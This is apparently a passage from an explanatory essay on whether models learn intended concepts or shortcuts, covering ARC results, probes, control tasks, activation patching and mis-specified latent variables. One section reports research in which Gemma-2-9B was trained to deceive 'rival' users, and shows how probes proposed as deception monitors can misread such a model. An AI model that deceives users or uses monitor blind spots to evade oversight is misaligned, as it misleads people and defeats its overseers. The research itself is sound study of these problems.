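With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and for Claude, 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place, so they could describe the right rule and still fail to produce the right grid. Even on text, Claude's accuracy without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids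 in the wrong format. Low accuracy, like high accuracy, is therefore unreliable evidence of which concept a model has.

One weakness of the comparison is that people never saw the numbers, so they couldn't have used shortcuts based on them. Beger and colleagues accept this. They dispute the inference, made in earlier work, that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction.

The researchers also ran a small test on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, using the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. They replaced each number with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, which leaves the puzzles logically the same. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They think the model became too used to the numbers in training. Unusual symbols may instead just be harder to process, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

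Newer models do far better on ARC itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model with that score can't be relying much on shortcuts that often fail on the test grids, but the score doesn't show how many of its correct answers come from shortcuts that happen to work.

### Ten tests for every rule

Testing each rule more often can catch those shortcuts. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new puzzles for each concept. Every puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a rule that relies on an accident of the demonstrations has ten chances to give a wrong answer. In a final check of all 1,600 puzzles, a reviewer judged four to be faulty, and the researchers revised them.

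They tested eight reasoning models whose parameters are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, solved 63.5% of the test grids on average. It solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. It scored 83.3% on "centre", but only 36.3% on "same and different" and 33.3% on "count".

If the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, far below its strict score of 23.2%. It therefore solved some puzzles much more consistently than others, as one would expect if it had found the rule for some of them. A model that knows a rule can still make slips, and with a 90% chance of drawing each grid correctly, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Requiring all ten to be right makes it much harder for a model using a shortcut to pass, but a failure may just be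 a copying error.

Too few demonstrations may also be part of the problem. The researchers trained a much smaller model, VARC, from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles with three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24. Extra demonstrations rule out more of the wrong rules, just as the AND task ruled out the swapped digits.

The eight models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC and 31.2% on the new puzzles. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new "count" puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as stripes over the original grid.

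To study how models represent the puzzles internally, Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations after the third demonstration and averaged them over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles that share a property have more similar activations than two that don't, where 50% is chance. At the layer with the clearest pattern, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell slightly, to 71.6%.

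The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by what to do than by ideas like "inside". This is a real abstraction, shared by puzzles that look quite different, but it is mostly not the one the benchmark is named after. The model may still have the concept "inside", since overall similarity can hide a property that affects only part of the activations. The researchers also note that they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

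### Separating a concept from its proxy

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The simplest splits an ordinary test set into groups and scores the model on each, which would reveal a classifier that works only on well-lit cats. Another scores the model on a changed distribution, such as pixelated photographs. The most precise is a contrastive test, which changes one thing about an input and checks how the output changes.

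Contrastive tests need two kinds of minimally different pairs. The first kind changes the concept but not the suspected proxy, as with a lawn before and after a cat walks onto it, so the model's answer should change. The second changes the proxy but not the concept, as with the same cat on a sofa and on a lawn, so the answer should stay the same. The second kind is not enough on its own, because a model that labels every image "cat" would pass.

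How researchers add up the results also matters. The four combinations of cat or no cat with sofa or lawn form a complete set:

| Rule | Average accuracy | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the cat | 100% | 100% |
| Answer from the sofa | 50% | 0% |
| Always say "cat" | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 6.25% |

All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only when every answer in a set is correct, so the sofa rule and the constant answer both score zero. Under average accuracy, each scores 50%. The advantage of all-or-nothing scoring is larger when a shortcut works most of the time. A rule that gets nine of the ten variants right in every set has an average accuracy of 90% but an all-or-nothing score of zero.

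Researchers can also vary the task. Mondorf and colleagues cite work in which models stated an ARC rule correctly but applied it inconsistently when classifying examples, producing new ones or working backwards. A person who understands the concept "inside" can usually do all of these, so a model's success at only one is weaker evidence that it has the concept.

### The inductive bias probe

All these tests check a model on the task it has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests how a model learns a new task. When a few examples fit many rules, a model that has organised its knowledge around a concept should have an inductive bias towards rules based on that concept.

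For the cats and sofas, one could take a trained network and teach it a made-up label, "blip", using only cats on sofas as blips and empty lawns as non-blips. These examples fit both "cat" and "sofa". If the network then calls a cat on a lawn a blip, its bias is towards cats. A single case could be a fluke, so the method uses many small datasets:

1. Choose the structure that the model is supposed to have learned, such as the position and speed of each planet.
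2. Generate small datasets whose labels depend only on that structure.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model briefly on each dataset.
4. Check whether the copies' predictions on new inputs depend on the structure too.

The best-known experiment tests whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's theory. Kepler could describe the planets' orbits accurately without knowing about gravity. Newton explained the orbits with a force,

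F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling objects and tides, so someone who has learned it can do much more than predict orbits.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and used an automated search to find the formula that best described its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and the search found different formulas for different samples of solar systems. The model behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for different cases.

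This is a good example of a model making near-perfect held-out predictions without the concept that its designers might have hoped for. It is limited evidence about other models, because this one had learned only from orbits. Even for this model, the result shows only that it didn't readily use Newtonian quantities in a new task. It might still have contained them in a form that it couldn't learn to use with brief training. In an invented case like the cats and sofas, a network that had the concept "cat" but could use sofas more easily would also fail the blip test.

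### Correlations nobody thought of

Each of these tests separates only the properties that its designer thought to separate. If a model answers correctly on all 300 photographs of cats away from sofas, its error rate on similar photographs is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result does not rule out that the model recognises cats by their collars, unless some of the cats had no collars.

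A model can solve every variant of a puzzle with a shortcut. One ConceptARC puzzle was about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4's rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top cover part of the one below. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring all the variants together would still have given it full marks. They found the shortcut by reading the rule, which isn't possible with a model that outputs only "cat" or "no cat".

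Testing every combination of proxies isn't practical. Ten suspected proxies, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and testing each with and without a cat takes 2,048 kinds of photograph. Researchers can start by changing one proxy at a time, but this could miss a model's reliance on two together, such as a sofa and indoor light. Generating the tests automatically, as Mondorf and colleagues did, lets researchers test more combinations, but only of properties that the program can vary.

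Public tests also become less informative once developers train on similar examples. Adding photographs of cats on lawns to the training data removes the sofa shortcut, which is a real improvement. But the model may then learn a new proxy that works on those photographs too, and the old test can't detect it.

Finally, someone has to know the right answers for the altered inputs. This is easy when a researcher adds a cat to a picture of a lawn or when a program simulates the planets. It is harder for a comment that moderators might call toxic, since changing one word can change their verdict. Researchers trying to separate "intends to help" from "acts helpfully while being watched" would face the same problem as with the friends who hide their feelings.

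## Can examining a model's internals settle which concept it has?

Behavioural tests can't distinguish between two concepts that give the same answer on every input the researchers try. But researchers who have a model's parameters can also study how it arrives at its answers. Most tools for doing this are themselves learned from examples and scored on held-out data.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations show which words are verbs. They run the model on some thousands of sentences, choose a layer, and record the activations h₁ to h_d for each word. They then train a linear probe, which computes

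s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

and answers "verb" if s is above zero. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model as it was. Finally, the researchers score the probe on words from sentences they held out.

A high score shows that the activations predict the label. It doesn't show that the model has the concept of a verb, because the probe itself may have learned which words are verbs. If the activations only identify each word, a powerful enough probe can learn a dictionary in which "eat" is a verb and "table" is a noun. The probe may also be reading a proxy that matches the label on all the sentences.

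### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the dictionary problem. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

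| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes words easier to tell apart.

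In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accepted the need for controls but objected to this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of any real language task.

Later controls test whether probes rely on particular proxies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50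 main probes did better than their shuffled controls, so they had picked up something besides position.

A control task can't reveal a proxy that nobody has thought of. On the original photographs of cats and sofas, a probe for "cat" would be 100% accurate using the sofa-only network's single number. If each photograph had a random label instead, the probe would be about 50% accurate, because a single 1 or 0 gives it almost nothing to memorise. The probe would therefore be highly selective even though it was detecting sofas.

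### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem with a small game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In the main version, each prompt also sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

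| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher trains a probe for the secret bit using only ally trials, and another uses the same trials to train a probe for the prescribed answer. Both have the same activations and labels, so they get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. As with the cats and sofas, more trials of the same kind would not help.

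The two labels are opposites on rival trials. The paper scores probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing. Swapping the positives and negatives turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. On rival trials, therefore,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit.

For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.8 to two trials with bit 0, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two with bit 1, it scores 0 as a detector of the bit and 1 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

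Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a language model with public parameters, to play the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 at detecting the secret bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a simple probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Researchers have proposed probes of this kind as monitors for deception, and someone who saw only the 0.006 might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

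The better probe was fitted to rank both ally and rival trials correctly, so it isn't the other probe with its sign reversed. The secret bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, and no linear probe can compute an exclusive-or from those two facts alone. The activations must therefore contain more than the two facts stored separately.

Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will follow on new trials. Two other models in the study ended up giving every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was. Probes fitted on these models' ally trials detected the bit well above chance, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

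In another experiment, Jayabahu kept the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and varied only the wording of its instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each of 14 wordings and compared these with a single probe fitted on a fifteenth wording and reused on all 14. The new probes' scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the reused probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes got every held-out ally trial right, so ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer either, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986.

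The paper has one author and covers one game with one-token answers. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, while the one fitted on ally trials had about 350, and there was no comparison with equal amounts of data. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels.

The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. With an inferred bit, a probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals when it had to infer the bit, so the main result remains untested in that setting.

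### Equal outputs from different internals

Two probes can have equal held-out scores and read different things. Something similar is true of the models themselves. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that turn each input x into a list of numbers f(x), have another list g(y) for each possible label y, and set

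P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum is over all the labels y′. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, so a label is more probable if its list points in a similar direction to the input's. Many image classifiers and language models have a last layer of this form.

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, then one model's f is a linear transformation of the other's, by an established theorem. The theorem requires inputs and labels varied enough to fill the space of lists. A linear probe can then read anything from one model's last layer that it can read from the other's.

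Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly the same. In an invented example of this failure, two models place photographs on a map. Each label has an arrow of length 9 pointing towards its own photographs, which are 1 unit from the centre.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | east | east |
| Dog | north | west |
| Lorry | west | north |
| Ship | south | south |

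For a photograph of a cat, f(x)·g(y) is 9 for "cat", 0 for the two labels at right angles to it and −9 for the opposite label. Both models therefore give "cat" a probability of e⁹/(e⁹ + 2 + e⁻⁹), or about 99.98%, and they are equally confident about photographs of the other classes. They differ only in the remaining 0.02%, most of which Model A gives to "dog" and "ship" and Model B gives to "lorry" and "ship".

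In Model A, a straight line can separate the animals in the north and east from the vehicles in the south and west. In Model B, the animals are at opposite ends of one line through the centre and the vehicles are at opposite ends of another, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe could identify animals perfectly in A but not in B, although the two models would give the same answers on any realistic test set.

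Longer arrows bring the two models' probabilities still closer together without moving any photographs. In one of Nielsen and colleagues' constructions, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between the two models' representations stayed close to zero.

They also found rearranged categories in real networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, using only two numbers for f(x). Trucks ended up between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs had almost the same loss on the test set, 1.19 and 1.18, but their probabilities for individual images differed quite a lot. The example shows that models with similar scores can arrange categories differently, but it is weaker evidence about models with nearly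 equal outputs.

The paper also shows that if two models also agree closely on the log-probabilities of unlikely labels, their representations must be similar, though this guarantee was too loose to be informative for the CIFAR-10 networks. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. All of these results are about the last layer, and whether similar results hold for earlier layers is an open question.

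In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that a network can perform well despite having badly organised internals. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with what should be one piece of information split into several, and entangled, with parts that should be independent affecting each other. For example, a network might have separate detectors for cats indoors and cats outdoors, and the indoor detector might also affect how it recognises dogs. A probe that added the two detectors' outputs would identify cats perfectly despite the split.

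*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such faults mostly don't show up in ordinary data, and that two representations can match on everything observed but respond differently to interventions. If someone switched off the indoor cat detector, the network would still recognise cats outdoors and would get worse at recognising dogs.

### Swapping values between runs

Interventions can also show whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. A common kind is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. If the copied activations stand for a variable in some simpler algorithm, the network's answer should change as the algorithm predicts.

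The puzzle about two pairs of shapes makes a good example, with its algorithm of checking each pair and then comparing the results. A small network, slightly simpler than one described by Geiger and colleagues, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1 and computes

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
d = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|.

It answers "alike" if d is 0. As before, u₁ and u₂ together should stand for the check on the first pair.

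The base input is 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, all four units are 0, and the answer is "alike". The source input is 0, 1, 0, 0. Its first pair differ, and the units are 0, 1, 0, 0. If we copy the result of the first check from the source into the base, the algorithm has "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so it answers "not alike". The network should now give the same answer.

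| Units copied | Units after copying | Network's answer | Agreement with the algorithm over all 256 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ and u₂ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | not alike | 100% |
| u₁ only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | alike | 66% |
| u₃ and u₄ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | alike | 50% |

The last column gives interchange intervention accuracy, as a percentage across every combination of 16 base inputs and 16 source inputs. The network solves the puzzle perfectly in all three rows, so its ordinary accuracy couldn't have shown which units carry out the check.

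The table also shows why researchers need to say which parts of the network stand for which variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a detailed system and a simpler one can agree under all the matching interventions even if no one knows where the detailed system represents each variable. A stricter version of causal abstraction therefore divides the network's units into separate blocks, one for each variable and another for the units the algorithm leaves out.

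### Maps that fit any algorithm

Networks that learn from examples rarely keep a variable in a tidy pair of units. Researchers therefore use distributed alignment search, which looks for a better set of coordinates in three steps:

1. Transform a layer's activations with a map that can be undone, such as a rotation.
2. Copy some of the transformed numbers from the source run into the base run.
3. Undo the transformation and let the network continue.

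Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. As with a probe, a good result may therefore be due to the learned map and not the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's internals and an algorithm can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can lead to every possible output. It also requires the network to have enough units, arranged in an order that suits the algorithm.

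The reason is roughly that the activations in each layer still identify the exact input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to look up the value that the algorithm would have computed for that input and output it as one of the network's variables. After a swap, undoing the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map itself has then solved the task, using the network's activations.

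Flexible maps did something similar in practice, achieving an interchange accuracy of over 80% on networks with random parameters in a version of the shapes puzzle. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size.

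*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like these to a well-known neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should test any explanation against specific alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious comparison, since it can't have learned the concept.

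One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the network itself, and they may miss a variable that a network stores in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored in a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do use such forms. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for non-linear encoding in some networks.

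Another reply is to test the map more strictly on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that one can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on ordinary held-out examples but did badly when the test sentences contained only names missing from the training sentences. Splitting the data by name revealed a failure that a random split had hidden, as splitting handwriting samples by writer can.

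### Many explanations for one network

Even a tiny network can have more than one good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. Many algorithms can do this. For instance, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

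They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They then started from two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the interventions couldn't show which one the network used.

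Repeating this with other small networks gave similar results. Fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In the earlier example of binary digits, an additional task similarly ruled out an unintended reading. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the explanations for a large language model this way, so it is unknown how far the problem extends to them.

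Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that works may be good enough. But this reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a network has the concept "cat", because two explanations may both pass every test so far even though only one includes that concept.

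Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues could not narrow the candidates to one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that having an extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation.

The best-fitting explanation may not be the most useful one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that solves the shapes puzzle but treats one pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network never makes a mistake. To say that the network misjudges the pair, we need the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may also predict better in new cases, and they expect that studying generalisation and prediction will answer questions about which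 maps to allow.

### Four standards for a belief

Since no single test is enough, researchers can combine several. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four for deciding whether something inside a language model represents what the model believes. In simplified form, they are:

- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true.
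- Coherence: its values for related sentences fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
- Uniformity: the same representation works across different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: what the model does depends on the representation.

Each standard rules out candidates that pass others. A representation with all the truth values reversed would still give a sentence and its negation values that add up to 1, but it would fail on accuracy and on a stricter test of coherence. If the original values are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.75 for "A and B", the reversed values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. This makes "A and B" more probable than A alone, which is impossible.

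Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be approximately coherent, so coherence can't identify a belief by itself. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a structure that matches the truth on the tested sentences may not match it on others. Uniformity helps, because a representation that works the same way everywhere would let researchers find the model's beliefs about new subjects. Uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle. They also acknowledge that some accounts of belief, such as Dennett's intentional stance, require no internal representation.

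The results of Jayabahu's game show how a probe can do well on one of these standards and poorly on another, though the game wasn't designed around them. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial was perfectly accurate on held-out rival trials. The game didn't test coherence, because it involved only one fact at a time.

The results on uniformity were mixed. In the later layers of one version of Gemma, a probe fitted on some templates for the inferred bit scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on other templates. But in the reward-trained Gemma, Jayabahu found that probes fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits.

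The evidence that the model used what the probe found was weakest. Jayabahu tested whether pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction would make it tell rivals the truth. At most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In a version of Gemma that was only instructed to deceive, pushing along the ally-fitted probe's direction had a larger effect at one layer than pushing along the more accurate probe's direction. These pushes were the same on every trial, so even a large effect might only have meant that they favoured one answer. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying a value that depends on the trial.

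Passing all four tests would be much better evidence than a high probe score, but some proxies could still pass. The proxy "what a well-informed person would say" is accurate, coherent and uniform, and using it would help a language model predict the human writing it is trained on. To distinguish this proxy from the model's own belief, researchers would need sentences on which the two differ. The accuracy test also requires sentences that researchers already know to be true or false, and they have no such list for what a model intends.

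## What can stand in for a missing label?

Designers can't look up what a person intends, but they could try to infer it by building a model with intent as a latent variable and fitting it to predict what people do. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict the observed variables very well and still have the wrong values for the latent ones. Economists who want to know what a new policy would do face the same risk, as do engineers who infer a driver's aims from their driving.

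### A straight line through part of a curve

A statistical model is a family of descriptions, one for each setting of its parameters. The model is well-specified if some setting matches the process that produced the data, and mis-specified if none does. With a well-specified model, the setting that predicts best gets closer to the true one as the data grow, if different settings lead to different predictions. That condition can fail, as in the earlier epidemic example, where the equations were right but two very different pairs of parameters fitted the early data.

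A mis-specified model has no true setting to find. Most models are probably mis-specified, since the online notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* says we should rarely think that our models are well-specified.

Steinhardt gives the example of a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with no noise, and we have unlimited examples from one stretch of the curve.

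| Examples come from | Best line | Typical error on that stretch | Prediction at x = 0 (truth: 0) | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x between 0 and 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 2.83 |
| x between 2 and 3 | y = 5x − 6.17 | 0.07 | −6.17 | 8.83 |

The question of whether the slope is 1 or 5 has no answer, because the curve has no single slope. Neither line overfits, because each has only two parameters and was fitted to unlimited examples without noise. All the error is bias, so more examples from the same stretch would give the same line. Held-out examples from that stretch would confirm that the line is typically off by only 0.07.

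### Drinks and temperature

Steinhardt's second example is a model that explains which drinks people buy by how much they want each one, which economists call utility. Unlike a slope, which is just a number in a formula, a person's tastes seem real whether or not anyone has a good model of them. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no information about temperature.

Suppose that half of all days are warm, and that a customer buys a cold drink on 90% of warm days and a hot one on 90% of cool days. A standard choice model says

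P(cold drink) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)),

where u is how much more the customer wants the cold drink than the hot one. The true value of u is about 2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cool ones. A model without temperature needs one value for every day, and the best is u = 0, which means that the customer doesn't care. It correctly predicts that half of the purchases will be cold drinks, and it will go on doing so in held-out data with the same weather. In a heatwave, it will still predict 50% when the answer is 90%.

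Moving the utilities closer together is one of three distortions that Steinhardt describes. The model may also become less certain about the utilities, or use something that correlates with the weather. If the records show which customers wore sunglasses, the model will infer that people in sunglasses like cold drinks. This improves the held-out score, but giving out sunglasses in January would not make customers want more cold drinks.

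Naming a variable "utility" doesn't make it represent the customer's utility, just as naming one "pedestrian" didn't make a self-driving car's network use it to represent pedestrians. Models of human choice nearly always leave out some factor that affects the choice, such as the temperature. Such errors matter most when someone plans to change the situation. Steinhardt gives the example of timber auctions, where a seller who has misjudged what the bidders want will also misjudge how they would bid under new rules.

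### Good predictions in many situations

Steinhardt proposes counting a value for a latent variable as good if it leads to good predictions across a wide range of situations, including ones that could have occurred but didn't. He calls this counterfactual reasoning.

Both examples show why this would help. A line fitted to the curve from 0 to 3 has a typical error of at least 0.67, about nine times the error on either short stretch, so the mis-specification becomes obvious. A prediction for a heatwave would show that u = 0 is wrong. More generally, if a feature of a person's tastes would change what they do in one of the situations, the model has to get that feature right.

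However, ruling out every straight line doesn't produce the curve. A feature that makes no difference in any of the situations also stays undetermined. Steinhardt admits it isn't clear how to train a model this way, because we usually don't observe what would have happened.

One reader of the essay also questioned how counterfactuals could get around mis-specification, since predicting them takes a model that may itself be mis-specified. The same reader recommended methods that combine two models and give the right answer if either is correct. This is a fair criticism of using counterfactuals as a method for building models, but they can still serve as a standard for judging models built in another way.

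The same reader pointed out that a correlation can hold very widely without being causal. Siblings' eye colours are correlated almost everywhere, but neither causes the other. Steinhardt's standard can distinguish such a correlation from a causal relationship only if the situations include the relevant intervention, as he says they should.

Another commenter blamed limited data, because even a well-specified model can go wrong with too little data. The epidemic example supports this, but the drinks example shows that mis-specification is also a problem, because a million more purchases without temperatures would leave u at 0.

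A more optimistic commenter argued that a capable system wouldn't keep fitting a line to an obvious curve, but would try other families of models until one appeared well-specified. This seems right for the curve, which visibly bends even between 0 and 1. It is less convincing for a customer's tastes, because the system could learn to predict every purchase without any variable that represents what the customer wants. Another commenter wondered whether a perfect model of a person would have to include every neuron. Such a model might be well-specified, but designers would still have to find the person's intentions in it.

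### Accuracy from agreement

Statisticians can also make up for missing labels by comparing several imperfect judges with each other. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, watch recordings of people speaking and decide whether each speaker is lying. Half of the speakers are lying, but nobody knows which half. A agrees with B on 74% of the recordings and with C on 74%, while B and C agree on 68%. How accurate is each judge?

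We can work this out if each judge is equally good at recognising lies and truths, and if their errors are independent. Write +1 for "lying" and −1 for "truthful". The correlation between two judges is then the share of recordings on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, which gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. Let a be the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth, so that a judge with 90% accuracy has a = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two judges is the product of their values of a:

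a_A × a_B = 0.48
a_A × a_C = 0.48
a_B × a_C = 0.36.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a_A² = 0.64, so a_A is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The other two values are 0.6, so B and C are 80% accurate. As a check, A and B should agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the time.

This calculation uses no labels, but it also has to assume that the judges do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 20% would produce the same agreement. We can then weigh their votes. If B and C think that a speaker is lying and A disagrees, the odds are 16 to 9 that the speaker is lying.

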